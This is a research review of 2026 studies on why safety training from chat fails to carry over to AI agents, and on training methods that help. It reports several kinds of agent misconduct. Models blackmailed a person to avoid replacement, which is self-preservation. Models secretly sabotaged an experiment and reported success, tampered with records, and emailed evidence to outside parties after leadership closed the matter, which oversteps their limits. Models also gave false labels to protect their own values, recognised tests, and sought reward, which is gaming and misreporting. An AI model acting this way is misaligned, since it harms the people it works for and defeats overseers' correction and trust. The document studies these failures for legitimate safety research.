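An agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. A chat model asked to falsify a school grade only has to refuse in writing, but a model that can edit the school's records must also leave the grade unchanged. Most safety training examples are short conversations, so agent tasks test whether safe behaviour carries over to a new setting as well as to new wording.

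For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with one version for plain chat and two for a model with tools. They used fixed rules to check the tool calls for problems such as a missing approval or a request for protected data. Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those (52%). The rate for the other four models was between 10% and 29%. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but this is weak evidence that it is safer, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

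The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may explain part of the gap. A safety reminder in the system prompt narrowed the gap in all five models, from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. In four models, the internal refusal signal was weaker when tools were present. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its level in chat, this eliminated 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model made no call rather than a safer one.

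A model can refuse a request and act on it at the same time. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found cases of this in all six leading models they tested. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven smaller models harmful requests with a link to a relevant web page. In a third of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Fetching a page is a mild action, but the result shows that developers can't infer from a written refusal that the model took no action.

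Nawal and colleagues trained each of seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the data. In three models, tool calls on harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models still made at least 95% of the harmless calls. In the other four, the training disrupted tool use in general. This is only pilot evidence, with one run per model, but it shows that refusals learned in text can carry over to actions.

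Safety also varies within a single session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that seven models became 9% to 52% safer when the harmful request came after a few ordinary agent tasks.

### The agentic misalignment test

In all these experiments the user asks for something harmful, but an agent might also do harm that nobody asked for. In 2025, Anthropic published a test of this by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who called the behaviour agentic misalignment. The test is a honeypot evaluation, a scenario that gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave.

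In the best-known scenario, the model works at a fictional company and can read and send emails. The emails show that the company is about to replace it and that the person responsible is having an affair. According to *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* gives 95% for a different Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

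The researchers tested 16 models. These rates come from a text-only version of the scenario. According to The Decoder, the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and, in the most extreme case, cancelling an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

The researchers deliberately left the models a choice between failing at their goal and doing harm. A real agent usually has other options, so the rates don't estimate how often one would blackmail someone in ordinary use. But the models often caused harm even when instructed not to. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that blackmail was more frequent when a model's written reasoning treated the scenario as real, which suggests that the models weren't merely playing along with a test.

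### Why chat training left a gap

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to find out why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had behaved this way. They considered three causes:

- The safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training for capabilities.
- The safety training had gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on expectations from pretraining.

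They think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, which had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. They suggest that in an agent scenario, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. Many of the stories about AI in its pretraining text are science fiction in which the AI turns against people.

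In a test where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character, and that the training had less effect under a new name. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

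The evidence against accidental reward is fairly good. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a scaled-down run of the safety training on a smaller model. Misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off early, whereas training that rewarded blackmail should have made it rise. The possibility that misalignment spread from capability training is harder to rule out, because the run focused on safety data and left out most of the tasks suspected of causing it.

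Work on another model shows that such a spread is possible. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of agents at work and gave it a scenario from the same test where it could leak confidential information.

| Training records | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
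| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records after removing those actions | 24.6% |

Training on even harmless agent data made leaks more common, and deleting the harmful steps made no difference. Dixit trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning and used only one prompt per scenario, so the result doesn't show that capability training caused Claude's behaviour. But it means Kutasov and colleagues needed a more direct test to rule out that cause.

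Other research also suggests that safety training on chats can leave agents unsafe. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human preferences repaired a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agent tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) was meant to measure how further training erodes an agent's safety, but it found that the models it started from already behaved unsafely, even on legitimate requests.

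### Good conduct, and the reasons for it

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not use those means, and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The share of misaligned runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

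The researchers then added an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and deleted it before training. The model resisted the temptation in both the old and new transcripts, but in the new ones it more often discussed its values and explained its decision. Training on the new transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

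| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because 3 million tokens of advice conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. In the advice data, the user faces a dilemma and the model only gives an opinion. It doesn't have to use a tool or decide its own fate. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests ways to speed up the approvals, but leaves the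 decision to the people responsible.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. A copy of Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

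*SIGMA* (2026) supports the main finding with a different method. In its experiments, training models on single-turn conversations about dilemmas, by imitation or reinforcement learning, made them safer in two agent tests, including the agentic misalignment test. A comparison method that used carefully selected safety data improved the score on that test by less.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

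If the model falls back on expectations it learned in pretraining, changing them should help even without new examples of good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training a base model on artificial documents, then giving it a small amount of general chat training. The documents included blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is higher than the 22% in the table because these models had much less training and the figure covers only blackmail.

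Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator explaining how the AI character set boundaries or stayed calm. The stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with those documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

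To check whether later training would erase these gains, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model and trained each further with reinforcement learning on safety tasks. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better afterward. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* reports a similar result for agents, which kept 84% of the gains from safety training after later training for helpfulness. Neither experiment shows that the gains would survive a long run of reinforcement learning on capabilities.

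Kutasov and colleagues also tried a much simpler change. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to their existing chat tasks, leaving the users' messages unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request. The model's scores on the honeypot tests improved faster when training included these tasks, an effect they describe as small but significant. Because they changed the tools and the system prompts together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

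### Training on the test

A test covers a small sample of the situations a model may face, and its score is informative only if that sample is representative. Suppose a model misbehaves in 200 of 1,000 kinds of situation, and a test covers ten of them, including two of the bad ones. The test shows a 20% failure rate, which matches the true rate. If the developer then trains the model on near-copies of those ten until it passes them all, the test shows 0%, but the model still misbehaves in 198 of the 1,000, or 19.8%.

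Training on the near-copies of the agentic misalignment test had a similar result. It lowered the score on that test but did not reduce misalignment on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which another model probes for many kinds of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of that assessment than models trained on either amount of near-copies. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

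Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on near-copies of the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Sonnet 4.5's low rate may also be partly due to recognising the test. When researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

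The advice data is not entirely independent of the test either. The researchers generated it starting from a description of the behaviour they were worried about, and they compared many datasets by their scores on the honeypot tests. Choosing the dataset with the best score also fits the training to the test, though less directly than copying the test's scenarios. The result on the broader assessment is therefore better evidence of carry-over than the fall to 1%.

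Newer models' scores on the agentic misalignment test are also harder to interpret, because the scenarios have been public since 2025 and the models may have read about them in pretraining. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Kutasov and colleagues used in most experiments, finished pretraining before the test came out. In a small replication reported in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four newer models, three of them from the cheaper ranges of OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic, mostly refused in the blackmail and espionage scenarios. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

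Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. Their tests cover a finite set of failures, so a perfect score can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested scenarios. They ran all the experiments at one company, mostly on its small and medium-sized models. They also can't fully explain why the methods work, for example why models learn the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same content.

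They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports this in one case. A model trained on documents learned that cheating on tasks is compatible with being well behaved, and it defended this belief in debate. But the model still became misaligned when it later learned to cheat. Using training prompts that presented cheating as acceptable did protect it.

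### A wrapper or a character?

The wrapper view predicts the gap between chat and agents. Safety training changed the model's behaviour in conversations, but the older behaviour reappeared in settings the training had not covered. Imitating good conduct had only a weak effect, and near-copies did not improve behaviour elsewhere, so these changes also seem narrow. The effect of the unused tools fits this view too, because the description of a tool that nobody needs should not affect a model that has learned a general principle.

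The effects of the advice data and the stories are much harder to explain as a wrapper. Neither dataset resembles the test in format or in the action it requires, yet both changed the model's behavior on it. On the character view, someone who gives principled advice about other people's dilemmas would probably not blackmail anyone, so training on the advice should shift the model towards such a character. Training on the stories would make well-behaved AI characters more probable in general.

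The advice data may simply have taught the model to list its options and weigh each one before acting. In the example that Kutasov and colleagues print, the trained model goes through five options, rejects blackmail and accepts being replaced. This habit could carry over to agent tasks without any change in the model's character. Researchers could distinguish the habit from a change of character by making the model act immediately, without writing out its deliberation.

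The name effect fits both views. A different name could bring out a different character, or it could be a cue that the safety training had never covered. Either way, the models had not fully adopted the Claude character. Even after training on the constitution, they gave different answers about their values when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. These experiments changed how often the models blackmailed, but none suggests that the models lost the ability to do it.

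### The failures of summer 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) use simulated workplaces to look for new failures in newer models, and describe four kinds.

In the first scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the training run did nothing, and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked directly. In the second scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company send investors a misleading figure, then deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder.

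The third scenario put Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional version of Anthropic that was about to publish a misleading safety result. After leadership closed the matter, the model tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, it gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and drafted a message for her to post to other companies. The fourth failure concerns models that label other models' behaviour.

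The table shows how many runs out of 20 had each kind of behaviour, for seven of the models. In an "open" intervention, the agent blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Open intervention | Tampering with records | Leak to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
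| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted each scenario against particular models, which probably raised those models' rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the situation might be a test. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of nearly 14%.

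The three Claude models in the table all have perfect scores on the original blackmail test, but they still took unauthorised actions elsewhere. They tampered with records much less than most of the other models. The search for scenarios doesn't explain this difference for Opus 4.5, because the researchers developed the fraud scenario largely by testing it on that model. Its safety training may have carried over to the fraud scenario, but the companies' models differ in too many ways to be sure.

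The labelling experiment is the most informative about what carries over. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The models had to label whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The prompt also described what would happen to the labelled transcripts.

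Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when the prompt stated that a "no" would help train future models out of such refusals, and in 3.3% when it stated that a "yes" would. The transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the stated consequence. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls under the first prompt, but the transcripts featured values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

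A concern about surveillance and distress carried over to a clerical task and led the model to give false answers. This fits the character view better than the wrapper view, which doesn't predict this kind of failure. Wide carry-over can therefore cause harm when a model's values conflict with honest work. Even with an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%.

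## Whether principles and traits carry further than examples

An example of good conduct shows a model what to do in one situation, but several principles can usually explain the same example. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with advice and stories suggested that training on reasons carries over to unfamiliar settings better than training on conduct alone. Other studies from 2026 tested similar ideas with different models and methods. Some found large gains far from the training data, but one found that the effect weakened there.

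### One set of examples, two sets of values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. The fine-tuning data consisted of chats in which the assistant stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or for no further reason.

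The researchers wrote two model specifications, which are accounts of how a model should behave and why. One attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on artificial documents, each copy on documents about a different specification, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-American documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

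The formula from the character view shows how this could happen. In this invented example, the documents have made a thrifty character ten times as likely as a patriotic one, and ten chats about cheese follow.

| Character | Chance of choosing cream cheese | Weight after documents | Weight after ten chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Patriotic | 90% | 2% | 9% |
| No preference | 50% | 78% | 1% |

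The chats nearly eliminate the character with no preference, but they can't distinguish the thrifty character from the patriotic one, so the ratio stays at the ten to one set by the documents. This also fits Li and colleagues' finding that the documents had a weaker effect without the cheese chats.

The documents, however, explained the cheese preferences in terms of the values, so the models didn't have to infer a love of bargains from the preferences alone. The experiment shows that documents can settle an ambiguity in the examples, but not that a model would find the intended principle without them.

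### From explanations to agents

Li and colleagues then applied the method to the agentic misalignment test. They wrote a specification that explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't trust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers trained the models first on documents about this specification, then on single-turn chats that followed it.

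Training that included the documents cut the average share of misaligned runs from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Training on chats with written reasoning but no documents, a method based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. The documents therefore made a large difference in Qwen2.5 and a moderate one in Qwen3.

This is good evidence that training on documents and short chats carries over to long tasks with tools. It is weaker evidence that the training carries over to new kinds of temptation, because the specification directly covered self-preservation, the main motive in the test. Using a specification that never mentioned shutdown would be a harder test.

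More fine-tuning also reduced the advantage of the documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many chats to do equally well, and Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many when the chats included written reasoning. But with enough of those chats, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment even without the documents.

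When both versions score almost perfectly on a test, it can't show which would do better in a harder situation. The comparison also uses only one training run per setting and counts only the chats, not the 41 million tokens of documents. Still, it suggests that the documents are partly a quicker way to teach something that enough examples can also teach, at least when the examples include the reasoning behind the behavior.

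### Explained rules and more detailed rules

Developers disagree about whether a specification should rely on clear rules or on values that a model can apply with judgement. Those who favour values argue that a model taught the reason for a rule can apply that reason to cases the rule doesn't cover. Others argue that values are vague and that more detailed rules would leave fewer cases uncovered.

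Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added many subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Each model trained on the same amount of data about its specification. Both longer versions led to less misalignment than the rules alone, so added detail helped even without the reasons.

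The reasons had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. With the bare rules, this occurred in 20% of cases in Qwen2.5. Subrules reduced it to 12% and reasons to 2%. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Reasons may have worked better here because a subrule gives a model more text to reinterpret, while an explanation of the rule's purpose makes a self-serving reading harder to defend. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

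### Rewarding traits directly

Reinforcement learning is another way to teach something more general than an example. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They generated realistic conversations in twelve fields. Each conversation had criteria for grading how well an answer showed one of the traits. These conversations made up 5% of an OpenAI model's training mix, and the rest was standard tasks. The baseline model had the same starting point and amount of compute but trained only on standard tasks.

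One of their test examples shows the kind of change they wanted. A user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly, says they don't need a doctor and asks only for calm films. The baseline model recommended films. The model with trait training first explained the danger and urged the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist how to stop safely.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other teams or researchers had built independently, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The gains extended to a test of deceptive tool use, though the trait data didn't explicitly train tool use.

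A separate run is better evidence that traits carry over, because its trait data came only from health conversations. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with 14 significant gains and one significant decline. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its score on the questions Betley and colleagues used to measure emergent misalignment rose from 0.84 to 0.88, which could easily be chance.

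These results depended more on what the training rewarded than on which situations it covered. The model improved on seven of ten representative evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the traits, but it didn't improve significantly on any of them when they kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness.

Some of the improvement came from the trait-trained model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday chats. Refusals can't explain all of it, because the trait-trained model also scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused.

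The model may also have recognised tests and behaved better on them. It improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real traffic, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 evaluations works out at about 11.5 points. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, but the artificial tests could also overstate how much improvement users would notice.

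### Resistance to bad influence

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to push the models towards bad behaviour. A prompt describing a careless medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt describing a careful adviser improved both models by about the same amount, so trait training hadn't made the model ignore instructions in general. This comparison used the baseline with equal compute, so the difference probably comes from the trait data.

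The fine-tuning experiment is harder to interpret. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and measured how far the damage spread beyond medicine. On three broad tests of alignment, scores fell by 0.27 to 0.46 for a model without trait training and by 0.07 to 0.16 for the trait-trained model. But the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, and a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code might also have made the model's behaviour harder to change. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the traits. Repeating it with the equal-compute baseline would isolate that effect.

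It is also unclear how general these traits are. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on many alignment evaluations across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, though this was higher than expected by chance. If good conduct depended mainly on one underlying trait, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on the others. The low correlation suggests that good conduct depends on many partly separate tendencies, so a model's average score can rise even if training didn't improve its conduct in some areas.

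### Stories about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about hostile AIs in pretraining data makes models behave worse. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and changed only the material about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the training text consisted of artificial articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and chooses either well or badly.

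They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often each model preferred the harmful one. For one group of scenarios, the training text included thousands of documents about similar ones. The other group came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Training text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
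| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad choices | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good choices | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to the textbook questions. Adding bad examples did a small amount of harm, which did not extend to those questions. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the original model, at 45%, may have been mostly indifferent between the actions rather than having learned to prefer harmful ones.

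Tice and colleagues then put all the models through the same imitation and preference training. When prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about good choices picked the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the final 1% of the base model's training still gave most of the benefit. The documents didn't protect the model from emergent misalignment, and the study included no reinforcement learning or tasks with tools.

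### The midtraining null result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kind of document using training closer to that of a commercial reasoning model. The researchers started with three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good choices, a second on as many about bad choices, and the third on neither. They then gave all three fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, but no safety training.

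On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On seven chat evaluations, the documents' message made no consistent difference. The model trained on documents about good choices did better on a blackmail scenario, the model trained on documents about bad choices did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, and the two scored about the same on the other five. On agent tests of secret rule-breaking and cheating on coding tasks, the averages for all three models were statistically indistinguishable.

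Models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the untreated copy on every chat evaluation. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour more readily during reinforcement learning. If so, the documents' subject mattered more than the conduct they described. This result counts against a simple version of the character view, on which thousands of stories about treacherous AIs should make a treacherous assistant more likely.

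### What could reconcile the results

OpenAI reproduced Tice and colleagues' finding on the type of question used in the original study and found no consistent effect on kinds of test that study didn't include, so the two disagree little. OpenAI's results do conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found a large effect on agents. A team at Google DeepMind also adapted their method to Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model, and found gains on most tests.

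| Study | Content of documents | Training afterwards | Most distant test | Effect on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's specification and the reasons for it | Chats that follow the specification | Agent tasks | Large |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs making good or bad choices | General chats and some safety data | Two-option questions | Large |
| OpenAI | A sample of the same documents | Reasoning tasks, no safety data | Agent tasks | None on average |
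| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing chosen traits | Chats that show the traits | Agent tasks | Gains on most tests |

The missing safety training is probably an important part of the explanation. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the documents and chats together worked better than either alone. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its model had no training in carrying out the conduct they described. Google DeepMind's early attempts illustrate the problem, because after midtraining the models could name the intended traits when asked about good principles but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

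This can't be the full explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues' documents greatly reduced blackmail with only a little general chat training afterwards. Many of those documents were about Claude's constitution, whereas many of Tice and colleagues' documents describe invented AIs in laboratories and data centres. A model may not connect those characters with the assistant it plays. Tice and colleagues' documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative, so the difference isn't simply that one set gives reasons.

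The amount of text is a less likely explanation for the null result. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, roughly eight times as many as Li and colleagues used in their scaling experiment and not far below the 500 million in Tice and colleagues' late-stage versions. Model size alone doesn't explain the result either, since Google DeepMind saw gains on Gemini.

The long reinforcement learning run is harder to rule out, because only OpenAI's experiment, of these four, included one. In chat and agent tests, OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning had more effect than the choice of documents. Theory doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning should weaken or strengthen the documents' effect. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the group behind Tice and colleagues' study, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement learning can amplify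 a tendency the model starts with even when the reward doesn't depend on it. On that account, a small early difference could grow during training on mathematics.

An experiment could separate these explanations by putting both kinds of document through OpenAI's process, with and without chats that follow the specification, and testing the models before and after reinforcement learning. If Li and colleagues' documents also failed without the chats, lack of practice would be the cause. If the models behaved well at first but the difference disappeared after reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would be the cause.

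### Where the examples still matter

Google DeepMind's experience also shows that training on principles depends on the quality of the examples. The team fine-tuned Gemini on single-turn chats showing the chosen traits, which improved its behaviour on all four safety evaluations, including agent tasks and long conversations with a simulated user with delusions. Midtraining often added to the improvement. The team also went through weeks of failed attempts, many of which severely damaged the model's abilities.

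One dataset was meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but in nearly all of them the reply asked the user a question, so the model learned to ask for clarification even when asked what 1 + 1 is. If every example has the form "when X, do Y", the training data also fits "always do Y". The team wrote software to find such patterns and added ordinary chats to the training data. They also came to suspect that documents work better when they explain when not to follow a trait, but they didn't test this separately.

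### Building a character in from the start

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to supply the assistant's intended character throughout pretraining, instead of relying on fine-tuning to select one from those already in the text. They inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents. Half of the text in these documents was harmful and half was harmless. In each reflection, the future assistant comments on the preceding text in light of a written constitution. Fine-tuning on chats in the same style then attached this character to the assistant.

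The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. One version trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another trained on the same reflections only at the end. Early exposure gave better results on questions about the constitution and on moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. On the dilemmas, the early version scored about 4 percentage points higher in a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, and 19 points higher in the larger one. This suggests that the benefit could go undetected in small experiments, though two sizes can't establish a trend.

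Late exposure worked at least as well as early exposure for resisting jailbreaks. When Minder and colleagues removed the refusal direction, every model became vulnerable to harmful requests, but the models with early exposure kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas. Further training on chemistry lessons similarly raised the success rate of direct attacks from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. It also weakened the early-exposure models' values, though they stayed better than the other models'. Adding 3,000 safety examples to 60,000 chemistry examples brought the attack success rate back to about 2%.

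These results support the idea that values can be deeper than refusals, but the measurements limit what they show. Minder and colleagues recorded which of several options a model gave the highest probability, because models this small often hedge when they answer freely. The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning in the same style as the reflections, and did not appear after fine-tuning on ordinary chat answers. This further suggests that documents need to be paired with matching fine-tuning examples. Nobody has shown that the attachment survives long reinforcement learning.

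Tice and colleagues succeeded with documents introduced late in training, but their test questions were close to those documents. Early exposure helped most on dilemmas the training hadn't targeted, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Late training may be enough to teach a model which answer to give in a described situation without changing how it ranks values elsewhere.

### Varied training can spread the wrong strategy

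Trait training carries over partly because the same disposition earns a reward in many different situations. Other strategies can do this too, including working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty.

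They separated the two by changing what the model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on artificial documents stating that the grader prefers a coding style f and the developer prefers its opposite. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use f:

grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, developer opposes it) − rate of f (grader opposes f, developer prefers it).

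If the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of GPT-OSS 120b that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

In checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, but it stayed fairly flat and near zero when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against developers. In a test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise also depended much more on what it believed the grader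 rewarded than it had early in training.

This matters for interpreting trait training, because Jagadeesh and colleagues also taught their traits through a grader. A reward-seeking model could learn that graders reward honesty and then act honestly in any situation that resembles grading. The control with the helpfulness reward doesn't rule this out, since that reward gave the model no reason to learn this about graders. The gains on real traffic make this explanation somewhat less likely, but a model could treat those conversations as graded too.

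More variety in training might make the problem worse. Suppose a run makes 10,000 equal updates, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is reinforced 1,000 times if there are ten kinds, but only ten times if there are a thousand. A strategy that works on every task is reinforced 10,000 times in both cases. Variety therefore favours general strategies over narrow tricks, but it doesn't favour honesty over pleasing the grader unless some tasks reward them differently.

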